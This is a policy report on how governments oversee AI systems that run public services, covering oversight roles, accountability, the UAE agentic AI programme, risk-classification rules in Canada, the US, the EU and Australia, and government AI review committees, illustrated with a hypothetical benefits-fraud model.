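# Governance of AI systems that run public services: review committees, escalation to officials, backup systems and accountability

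## What it means for AI to run a public service

Public bodies use software to answer enquiries, assess taxes, pay benefits, time traffic lights and select people for investigation. Often the software only informs an official, who then decides. In an AI-run service, the software makes or carries out the decisions, and officials see only some of them. The deploying agency is the public body that uses the software and in whose name the software acts. Governing such a service means deciding who assesses the system before it goes live, which cases go to an official, how the agency stops the system if it goes wrong, and who is accountable for any harm.

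No government has handed its whole administration to AI. Much of what researchers know about the risks comes from older automated systems, some of them rule-based programs that few people would call AI today. Lessons from those systems apply only in part, so it matters what kind of software each agency used and how much power it gave that software.

### Degrees of delegation

The most limited form of delegation is to have AI advise an official. *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey-based report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of Alice, a Brazilian system that searches public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 Alice checked nearly 191,000 purchases and led to 203 audits, covering contracts worth about €4.15 billion. A flag from Alice starts an audit but does not cancel a contract. Alice still affects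 which purchases get attention, and those it does not flag are probably less likely to be examined further.

When software makes decisions by fixed rules, no official handles the ordinary case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued alleged overpayments of welfare between 2015 and 2019, is a well-known example. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed and the person could not disprove the averaged figure, the scheme raised a debt. People had written every step in advance, and the software did not use machine learning.

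Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a model trained on past investigations and called in people with high scores. The training process derived the scoring rule from thousands of earlier files, which makes the reasons for a particular score harder to state than if a person had written the rule. The scores determined whom the city investigated, and officials then decided what each investigation had found.

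When AI controls infrastructure continuously, its individual decisions are too small and too frequent for anyone to approve. Surtrac is a traffic-signal system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and first ran in Pittsburgh in 2012. It keeps recalculating how long each light stays green based on the traffic its detectors register, within limits that engineers set.

Agentic AI is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts in other computer systems with limited supervision, so it can complete a whole procedure. Omar Sultan Al Olama, minister of state for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), gave passport renewal as an example of a task suited to agents, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Such an agent would have to match the applicant to a record, check the photograph, take the fee and order the document, without an official involved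 at any step. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but the title does not determine what the software is allowed to do.

These degrees do not depend on how advanced the software is. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and it harmed people because it sent them the results as debts before any official had looked at them. A system can also move from one degree to another without a change in its code. For example, an advisory system becomes an automatic decision-maker when staff stop reading its recommendations before acting on them.

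### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe an official's role in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces a result and acts on it. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews the overall results without following individual cases.

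A caseworker who signs every benefit refusal is "in the loop", and an engineer in a traffic control room is "on the loop". A department head who decides how many errors the agency will accept and reads the error figures each quarter is "over the loop". One service can have people in all three positions.

Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in the process but not what that person can do there. A caseworker who has one minute per file, cannot see the evidence and is judged by the number of cases closed is formally in the loop but may add very little. Volume also limits which role a person can have. Nobody can approve every change of a traffic light, but a few hundred licence revocations a year are an ordinary workload.

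### Accountability

Overseeing a system is different from being accountable for it. In a widely used definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies).

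Bovens's definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Under it, an agency that publishes its code but answers no questions is transparent but not yet accountable. A complaints office that can only forward letters is not a forum, because it cannot judge anything.

Software is poorly suited to the role of actor because, although it can produce a text that explains a decision, it cannot lose its post or pay compensation. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation. There are usually several candidates, such as the company that built the model, the agency that bought it, the official who confirmed the result and the minister who wanted the savings, and each can blame another. An accountability gap arises when harm occurs and no forum can make anyone explain it, correct it or face consequences.

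### How far delegation has gone

The OECD found that 35 of the 36 member countries for which it had data used AI in at least one area of government (Germany and the United States did not take part). Of the 36, 27 (75%) reported using it in public services, compared with 22 of 33 in the previous round. AI was used in internal processes in 31 countries, but in policymaking in only 13 and in oversight of government itself in 12.

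These figures count countries, so a country with one chatbot counts the same as a country that pays pensions automatically. A system can also handle many requests without having much authority delegated to it. Iceland's chatbot Askur deals with 90% of citizens' correspondence, but its job is to help people find information and use services on the government's portal. Generative AI, which produces text and images, is most commonly used to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and search, a use reported by 20 of the 36 countries. The OECD interprets this as a preference for assisting staff over fully automating decisions. However, its data stop at the end of 2024, so they miss most of the recent interest in agents.

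### The programme of the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has announced one of the world's most ambitious programmes for delegating government work to AI. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. He said the purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, WAM. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs its taskforce. Most of the public record of the programme consists of WAM's reports and ministers' remarks.

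Each ministry and federal body has its own team under its minister or head. The Cabinet gave these teams the job of both converting services and setting the targets and indicators for judging the conversion, so they in effect assess their own work, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Ministers also have a personal stake in speed, because the April announcement made adoption and pace part of the government's assessment of them. It did not list accuracy among the criteria. Al Gergawi later divided the work into five tracks, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Al Olama leads the technology and data track. The strategy and governance track, under Huda Al Hashimi, aims to make complex decisions ten times faster.

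On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for federal bodies to develop and run their agents. By then the wording of the target had softened to a transition to models "supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures (WAM, 2026). The change may only be a translator's choice, but the difference in meaning is large. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, called 50% achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back full autonomy in complex areas.

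The strategy also aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. WAM gives no baseline for either target. Mira, an agent meant to let people request services in their own words, is expected to open to the public in March 2027. The National reports that seventeen national and international partners joined FedAI in the week of the Cabinet's approval.

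The published results are much more limited than the targets. In May 2026 the government launched agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) mostly describes tools that help staff work faster, which is closer to giving advice than to completing whole procedures. Al Gergawi counted about 140 agentic assistants at his own ministry. The first phase of the programme was spent building capacity, surveying services and setting priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). In October the government was still connecting ministries to FedAI, and WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026) lists the phased rollout of agents as part of the next phase.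 Half of the federal staff had completed their AI training by then, Al Olama said. None of these reports gives the share of services that agents now run, or an error rate.

Most of the published detail on human oversight comes from a panel discussion in Dubai on 14 October 2026. Al Olama said every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems continuously audit the agents, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said officials had reviewed all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. The firmest limit he gave was that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. A World Economic Forum framework, which used a different measure, rated half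 of 70 government functions ready for agents, with appointments, document checks and public information rated the most ready, according to the news outlet PYMNTS.

The control tower puts people on the loop, but how much they can do there depends on how many people read the logs and who may stop an agent, which neither newspaper reports. An agent's logged reasoning also may not reveal what caused its action. The livelihood rule rests on a minister's remarks, and neither newspaper cites a regulation behind it. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a principle of human oversight, but states it only in general terms. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes officials as keeping judgement over consequential matters, but quotes no official saying so.

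Al Olama said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. That identifies the actor in Bovens's sense, but not the forum, the body that could question the institution and impose consequences on it. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo describes governance in the Gulf states as often stronger in policy than in daily practice, and he wants every system to have a designated owner.

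### A benefits system in an invented city

A decision to stop someone's benefit affects their livelihood, so Al Olama's rule would keep AI agents away from it. A hypothetical city without such a rule can show where people might step in.

The city receives 50,000 benefit applications a month, of which 1,000 (2%) are fraudulent and 49,000 are honest. It uses a model trained on past cases to flag suspect claims and stop payment on them. Because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, each percentage point of honest applicants wrongly flagged means 490 people a month lose a payment they are entitled to, while each percentage point of fraud missed means the city pays ten claims it should have refused.

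People can first intervene before launch, when the city can reject the model, test it on old cases or limit what it may do alone. Legal duties may also apply, depending on how the law classifies the system. Manish Ranjan of the market-research firm IDC, in Computer Weekly, advises governments to establish which decisions software may take, which need human review and which must stay with people. A review committee, a standing group that assesses AI systems for a government, could help decide this. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 12 have such internal committees, and 14 require a risk assessment before deployment.

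Once the model is running, officials can intervene in single cases. An escalation is the transfer of a flagged claim to an official with authority to decide it. An override is the official's decision to replace the system's output, here by restoring the payment. If the official reviews the claim before the payment stops, an honest applicant may never notice. If the official reviews it only after a complaint, the applicant goes without money until the complaint is resolved, and someone who does not complain may never reach an official.

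Reviewing single cases helps little when the system itself fails. Suppose the city redesigns its application form, the model misreads one field, and the number of flags rises tenfold overnight. Someone then needs the authority to switch the model off, and the city needs a fallback mode, such as simpler software or manual work, to keep the service running. At ten minutes each, processing a month's applications by hand would take about 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 55 officials, whom the city may no longer employ.

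Afterwards, auditors, ombudsmen and courts can establish what happened and, depending on their powers, order or recommend a remedy. This stage is also weak in the survey, where 11 of the 36 countries audit systems after deployment and 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI. Inquiries also depend on the city's records. An auditor could not work out how many honest applicants had lost money without a record of the claims that the model flagged and the payments that officials later restored.

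## How systems are classified and what duties follow

An agency has to classify a system to know which safeguards it must provide. Officials answer questions about what the software does and whom it affects, and their answers give a risk level. That level determines the agency's duties, such as an outside review or a human decision in every case. A system is high-risk if its errors could seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. US federal policy calls such systems "high-impact".

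Canada, the United States, the European Union and Australia have each written a procedure of this kind. In all four, most of the answers come from the organisation that wants to use the system or from the company that built it.

### Which software the rules cover

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. Its definition expressly includes rule-based systems, whereas some regimes leave out simple software, however much harm it can do. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a tool falls within the directive if it supports a decision at any point in the process, even if it does not make the final decision.

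US rules cover a different set of systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets the current rules for federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. M-25-21 covers even very small models if they learn from data, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also excludes such software, but it does cover expert systems, which draw inferences from encoded knowledge.

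Robodebt averaged income using a fixed rule, so a similar scheme would fall within the Canadian directive but outside the US memorandum. Rotterdam's fraud model, which used machine learning, would fall within both. An agency could therefore avoid the US requirements by choosing cruder software, which would not necessarily be safer for the people it affects.

### Canada's questionnaire

In Canada, the senior official responsible for a programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) tells departments to fill it in when design begins and again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built. The department then publishes the final result on the government's open-data portal. It must review the assessment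 on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation, the steps the department has taken to reduce the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for people to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score, with no deduction below that threshold.

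The final percentage score determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above.

The deduction can change a system's level when its score is near a boundary. If the invented city's benefits model scores 96 of the 169 risk points, or 57%, it falls in Level III. If the city also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, and the model's risk score drops to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay in Level III. A single point on a question about consultation, for example, can therefore determine how much human involvement the directive requires.

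A department can also get a lower score because it lacks information. The Secretariat tells departments to answer every question, but to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. Questions about data carry almost a third of the risk points, and a department is least likely to be able to answer them when it bought the system from a supplier. A department that knows little about its supplier's data could therefore get a lower risk level than one that investigated the same data and found problems. The Secretariat can ask for supporting documents, but a department that did not know the answer may have none to give.

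The directive's April 2023 text imposes stricter duties at higher levels. Software may decide on its own at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level I requires no peer review. A department must consult at least one outside expert for a Level II or III system and at least two for a Level IV system. At all three levels, it must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The head of the department approves a Level III system before launch, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves a Level IV system. Staff training requirements range from none at Level I to recurring courses, with proof of completion, at Level IV.

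The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes changes to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and more detailed questions about systems and their impacts. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on a system's level. According to The Button Newsletter, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance.

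### The US list of high-impact uses

M-25-21 classifies AI uses without a points score. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to government services. Having a human review the output does not by itself take a use out of this category.

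To make the definition easier to apply, the memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These include deciding applications and continued eligibility for critical federal benefits, detecting fraudulent use of government services, and controlling traffic. An agency that thinks one of its listed uses does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to its Chief AI Officer, the official in charge of its AI policy. The officer can overturn that conclusion at any time, and OMB can ask to see it.

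The phrase "principal basis" is open to argument. An agency might say that a fraud score is only one of several things a caseworker considers, but whether that is true depends on what caseworkers do in practice. If they stop payment in 98 of every 100 flagged cases after a minute's reading, the score is the principal basis, regardless of the procedure manual. An agency can use its own records to check how caseworkers handle flagged cases, but the memorandum does not require this check before the agency removes a system from the category.

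For a high-impact use, the agency must carry out a set of minimum practices:

- It tests the system before launch, under conditions that reflect real use. If it cannot see the supplier's code or data, it has to test by other means, for example by sending queries to the system and examining the outputs.
- It writes an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
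- It monitors the system after launch, trains the staff who operate it and provides human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- It gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and takes feedback from users and the public.

The signature matters for accountability because it attaches a person's name to the residual risk, which is what remains after accounting for the agency's safeguards. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each decision, even about benefits, so a federal agency could let software stop a payment and offer human review only afterwards.

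Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply, with two exceptions. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where it can. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot, so a large agency's pilot could affect many claimants before the agency has to finish an impact assessment.

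As far as law and policy allow, agencies must publish a summary and justification of every waiver and of every decision that a listed use is not high-impact. But Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A claimant cannot sue simply because an agency ignored a minimum practice, although other laws may still protect them.

### The EU's duties for public bodies

The EU regime is legislation that applies to city governments as well as national ones. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that develops and uses its own system has both sets of duties.

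An annex to the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can still conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, which probably include models that score claimants for fraud.

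A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration requirement but cut two items from the form, including the provider's short summary of why the system was not high-risk. National authorities can still ask for the documented reasoning, but outsiders lose an easy way to compare the grounds that different providers give. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on how to classify systems, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

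Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an agency that runs the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs. *Obligations on deployers*, the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments, adds that deployers must tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Neither article requires an official to decide each benefit case, though data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

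The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most of the high-risk systems in the annex. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm could follow, and how they will oversee the system and handle complaints. The article exempts systems used in critical infrastructure, a category that includes safety components in road traffic. A city might therefore have to do an assessment for a benefits model but not for a traffic-control system.

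Very little of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use before that date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

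The grace period applies to a type and model of system. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit into service before December 2027, later units of the same unchanged design also qualify. If one authority used a benefits system in 2027, a city that installed the same design in 2028 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. An agency that wants to delay compliance has a reason to buy an old design and avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

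### Australia and New York State

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, version 2.0, took effect in December 2025, with the duties for individual systems phased in afterwards. The Digital Transformation Agency, which leads on government technology, wrote it for federal bodies. An agency first decides whether a use of AI is in scope. For example, a use is in scope if the AI will materially influence administrative decisions, could cause more than insignificant harm, or could significantly affect the public without human review. For each use in scope, the agency then names an accountable official, adds the use to an internal register and carries out an impact assessment that rates the risk as low, medium or high. High-risk uses need regular review and oversight from a board or senior executive.

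The policy gives agencies more discretion over human involvement than Canada's directive does, because no rating automatically requires a person to make the final decision. The public also sees less, because agencies publish a general statement of how they use AI but keep the register of individual uses internal. A claimant might therefore learn that an agency uses AI, but not that it used AI on their claim.

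State governments often run the benefits that affect people most directly, and M-25-21 does not bind them. New York tried to fill this gap with the LOADinG Act (the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act), which the governor signed in December 2024. The version the legislature first passed barred state agencies from using automated decisions in areas such as public assistance without continuing human review, and required regular impact assessments. Amendments in 2025 moved the emphasis to an inventory of systems, which the state's technology office maintains, and to protection for public employees whose work AI might replace. The public can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but unlike a rule on human review, an inventory does not stop the system from acting alone.

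### The city's benefits system under four regimes

Only the EU's rules would bind a real city directly. For the other three regimes, the table treats the invented city as if it were a federal agency. For the EU, it shows the duties that will apply once the delay ends.

| | Canada | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk level** | Level II or III, depending on the score | Presumed high-impact | High-risk | In scope; the agency rates the risk, probably as high |
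| **Assessment** | Impact questionnaire and outside peer review | Testing before launch and an impact assessment with an internal reviewer | Fundamental rights impact assessment, plus the provider's own checks | AI impact assessment |
| **Human role** | Level II: none required in each case. Level III: a person makes the final decision | Suitable oversight, and review or appeal afterwards | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | An accountable official; no fixed role in each case |
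| **Publication** | Questionnaire results and the peer review or a summary | Inventory entry, and summaries of any waiver or opt-out | Entry in the EU database and notice to affected people | General statement on AI use; the register is internal |
| **Who may exempt it** | No waiver by the agency, but its answers set the level | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The provider, unless the system profiles people | The agency, when it decides what is in scope |

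The Canadian result is the least certain and has the largest consequences for claimants. The city could describe a stopped payment as reversible and short-term, which fits Level II, since an official can restore the money. But the effects may last much longer for someone who misses the rent in the meantime, which points to Level III. The model could stop payments without an official reviewing them at Level II, while an official would have to decide every case at Level III.

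With a Level III rating, honest applicants whom the model wrongly flags might have the mistake corrected before their payments stop. Under the other three regimes, they might have to wait for a review or start one themselves.

The US classification would be the hardest for the city to dispute, because fraud detection is on the list and the model stops payment before any official has acted. If the city changed the process so that the model only advised caseworkers, the presumption would still apply, but the city would have a better argument for opting out.

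### Agencies that classify themselves

In each regime, the organisation that benefits from a low rating has a large part in choosing the rating. In Canada, the official who fills in the questionnaire is responsible for the programme that would use the system. In the United States, the Chief AI Officer must promote the adoption of AI and can also waive the safeguards. In Europe, providers decide whether their own products qualify for the exception, which would exempt them from costly duties.

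Outside scrutiny mostly starts after a system has been rated. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review at Levels II, III and IV, and lets the department choose the reviewers. A system that a department has wrongly placed at Level I therefore gets no peer review, although it most needs one. M-25-21 has the same weakness because the independent reviewer examines impact assessments for systems that the agency has already accepted as high-impact. Review committees can catch wrong ratings only if they also see the low-rated systems.

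There is still a good case for self-assessment. Programme staff know things that an outsider would take weeks to learn, such as which claimants struggle with online forms, how long an appeal really takes, and whether caseworkers have time to question a score. The Canadian Secretariat recommends a team that combines knowledge of service users, business processes, data and system design, and the department's own staff have much of that knowledge. A central office that had to classify every chatbot and document-sorting tool could also delay useful systems and have less time for dangerous ones.

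Vought makes the most direct argument based on speed. He tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose officials who answer for the programme's results. This gives the decision to someone who understands the service and will bear the consequences if it fails. But that official may also have promised savings, and will usually see the benefits of a quick launch before hearing complaints.

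Publication is the main check on these incentives, but it works better for some errors than for others. If a US agency declares that its fraud model is not high-impact, it should publish a summary that journalists, auditors and claimants' lawyers can challenge. There is no summary to publish if officials never recognise a tool as AI, or if a use falls outside the listed categories and the agency quietly judges it harmless. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual uses, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

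The number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance. An agency with no waivers may follow every minimum practice, or it may have classified its difficult systems as not high-impact, so that they need no waiver. To tell the difference, a reader of the agency's inventory would have to compare the number of uses in the listed categories with the number that the agency classified as not high-impact, waived or ran as pilots. This comparison would still miss any software left out of the inventory, which an auditor could look for in purchasing records and in the systems that staff use to process claims.

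Outsiders can check a Canadian system's score by recalculating it from the published questionnaire answers. They can see whether the system passed the mitigation threshold by a single point, and they can compare similar systems in different departments. They cannot easily tell whether the answers are true, because that requires access to the system, which the current rules give outsiders mainly when the rating is already high.

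To keep the advantages of self-assessment, a government could let agencies rate their own systems and have a central office re-score a random sample of the low ratings each year. The office would need to see the system and its case records as well as the completed form. If the office also scored unknown answers as high risk until the agency supplied evidence, agencies would have a reason to demand that evidence from suppliers before signing a contract.

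## How review committees are set up and what they can order

A review committee lets people outside a project question an AI system before a government relies on it. Some committees consist entirely of officials, while others include academics, lawyers and businesspeople. The Australian committees can only advise. In Bovens's terms, they can question an agency and judge its plans but cannot impose consequences. Internal boards at US agencies have more authority, but their members are less independent of the projects they discuss.

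### A system before Western Australia's board

The WA Office of Digital Government's *Terms of Reference* (2024) sets out how Western Australia's AI Advisory Board works. The invented city's benefits model, treated here as a state agency's project, serves as an example for each step.

The agency first assesses its own project under the state's AI Assurance Framework. It must send this self-assessment to the Board if the project costs more than A$5 million, receives money from the state's Digital Capability Fund, or still has a mid-range or higher risk after safeguards. If the benefits model cost A$2 million and the agency paid for it from its ordinary budget, the agency would have to submit the assessment only if the remaining risk was mid-range or higher. Under the terms, members should also look for projects that agencies failed to submit. They would have to hear about those projects from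 someone other than the agency.

In February 2025 the Board had seven members, five of them from outside government, and a state official chaired it. Four members make a quorum. The Board can invite other people to discuss a project, and a member with a conflict of interest must declare it and leave while the project is discussed. The secretariat sends members the papers at least five working days before a meeting. Between meetings, members are expected only to read papers and minutes, so they have little opportunity to test a model or go through its case files.

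At the meeting, members decide whether the agency has dealt adequately with the risks in the Framework. They might ask how many honest applicants the benefits model flagged when the agency ran it on old cases, and whether an official sees a flag before the payment stops. Suppose the model catches 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims each month but also flags 3% of the 49,000 honest ones, and payments stop at once. Then 1,470 honest applicants a month would go without payments until someone restored them.

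The Board could endorse the project in principle and recommend that an official check every flag before payment stops. At half an hour each, checking 2,270 flags a month would take 1,135 hours, or the full-time work of seven or eight officials.

The agency can decline to hire them. The Board's decisions are not binding and "cannot prevent the progress of an AI project". The agency does not have to reply in writing or explain why it rejected a recommendation. But the Board can refer the project to a council of senior officials. The secretariat also sends that council and the responsible minister a quarterly briefing on the projects reviewed and the advice given, so an agency that ignores the Board may have to explain itself to more senior people.

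The Board can also recommend that a project report back later. The Board usually meets once a quarter, although it can meet more often or decide matters between meetings. If the agency launched the model unchanged and reported back three months later, the model would have wrongly stopped about 4,400 payments by then.

### New South Wales: outside experts and mandatory referral

New South Wales formed the first committee of this kind in any Australian government, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. iTnews' *NSW govt calls on AI experts to join new committee* reported that the state's chief data scientist, Ian Oppermann, would chair it. The present chair, Edward Santow, is from outside the state government. He is a former Human Rights Commissioner and now co-directs the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney.

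Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists twelve members, ten of them from outside the state government. They include specialists in data science, privacy, ethics and cyber security. The two officials are Laura Christie, who leads the state's digital agency, and Rodney Smith, an assistant police commissioner. Both work for organisations that may submit systems for review, so the committee needs clear rules on conflicts of interest.

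Outside members do not guarantee a wide range of views. Three of the ten, including the chair, work at the same university. The government also controls appointments, and it chose seven of the current twelve members in a single round, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*.

Under Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), an agency answers 16 questions about a system in a workbook that calculates the risk level and lists the reviews the agency must carry out. If the risk is high or critical, the agency must add the system to its AI register and refer it to the committee's secretariat.

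The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot would be rated high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would have to complete cyber-security and legal reviews and a privacy impact assessment, meet accessibility requirements, and send the chatbot to the committee.

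Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* points out that an agency cannot complete the assessment and then decide for itself that nothing more is needed. The committee's advice is optional, but the reviews listed in the workbook are mandatory, which gives the process some force provided that the agency answers the questions accurately.

According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, an earlier framework sent projects to the committee if their residual risk was mid-range or higher, and it exempted widely available commercial applications. The threshold for referral is now a high rating, but the framework covers every use of AI, including uses outside formal projects. The committee could therefore see more or fewer systems than before.

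### The Australian federal committee

The Australian government announced its AI Review Committee on 22 June 2026. All six members work for the federal government. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named its chief executive, Chris Fechner, as chair. The other members are the Privacy Commissioner, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the head of the AI Safety Institute, and senior officials from the Public Service Commission and the Taxation Office. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, regulates how agencies handle personal information, so she is used to challenging them.

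The government deliberately chose to appoint only insiders. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted this with an earlier independent review of the public service, which urged officials to "look out, not in". The review also found that 58% of agencies believed they lacked the digital skills to match private businesses in delivering services.

The AI Review Committee advises on new uses of AI before deployment if their risk is still high after safeguards, or if the agency considers them highly sensitive, complex or novel. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the committee's task as helping agencies consider whether their proposed controls and safeguards are appropriate.

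Using residual risk as the trigger for committee review leaves a large gap. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* bases most of the extra duties for high-risk uses, such as a review at least every 12 months, on inherent risk, which is the risk before an agency counts its safeguards. But an agency could rate its benefits model as inherently high-risk and then lower the residual rating to medium because applicants can complain. It would then not have to send the model to the committee, even if nobody outside the agency had checked whether the complaints process worked.

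The Digital Transformation Agency could look for such cases. Agencies must report inherently high-risk uses to it once they have decided to deploy them, so it could compare those reports with the systems referred to the committee. A large difference might mean that agencies were overrating their safeguards. By then, though, the agencies would already have decided to deploy the systems.

Existing systems are also less likely to reach the committee, because its advice before deployment covers only new uses. It can examine a serious incident in an older system, but only after the agency has finished its own response. One system already in use, the Integrated Assessment Tool, sets funding levels for aged care from information that human assessors collect. It became mandatory in November 2025. Assessors could not override its results, and the health department received 834 requests for internal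 review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. iTnews does not report whether the tool uses machine learning or fixed rules. The committee could examine the tool only after a serious incident, and only if it counts as AI.

The Digital Transformation Agency promised to publish the committee's terms of reference after its first meeting in late June 2026, and communiqués from later meetings. If those communiqués leave out the agencies' replies to the committee's advice, readers cannot tell whether the advice changed anything.

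### Boards inside US agencies

M-25-21, the US memorandum on federal use of AI, required each large agency to convene an AI governance board within 90 days. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. Members must include officials responsible for technology, data, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights. M-25-21 tells boards to consult outside experts "as needed and appropriate", so a board can decide not to. An agency may use an existing body as its board.

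These boards have an authority that the Australian committees lack, because the deputy secretary who chairs them can order a programme to change or stop its software. The deputy secretary is usually the second most senior person in the department, but also has to meet its budget and savings targets. The privacy and civil rights officials on the board may have good reasons to object, but they work for the same department head as the chair.

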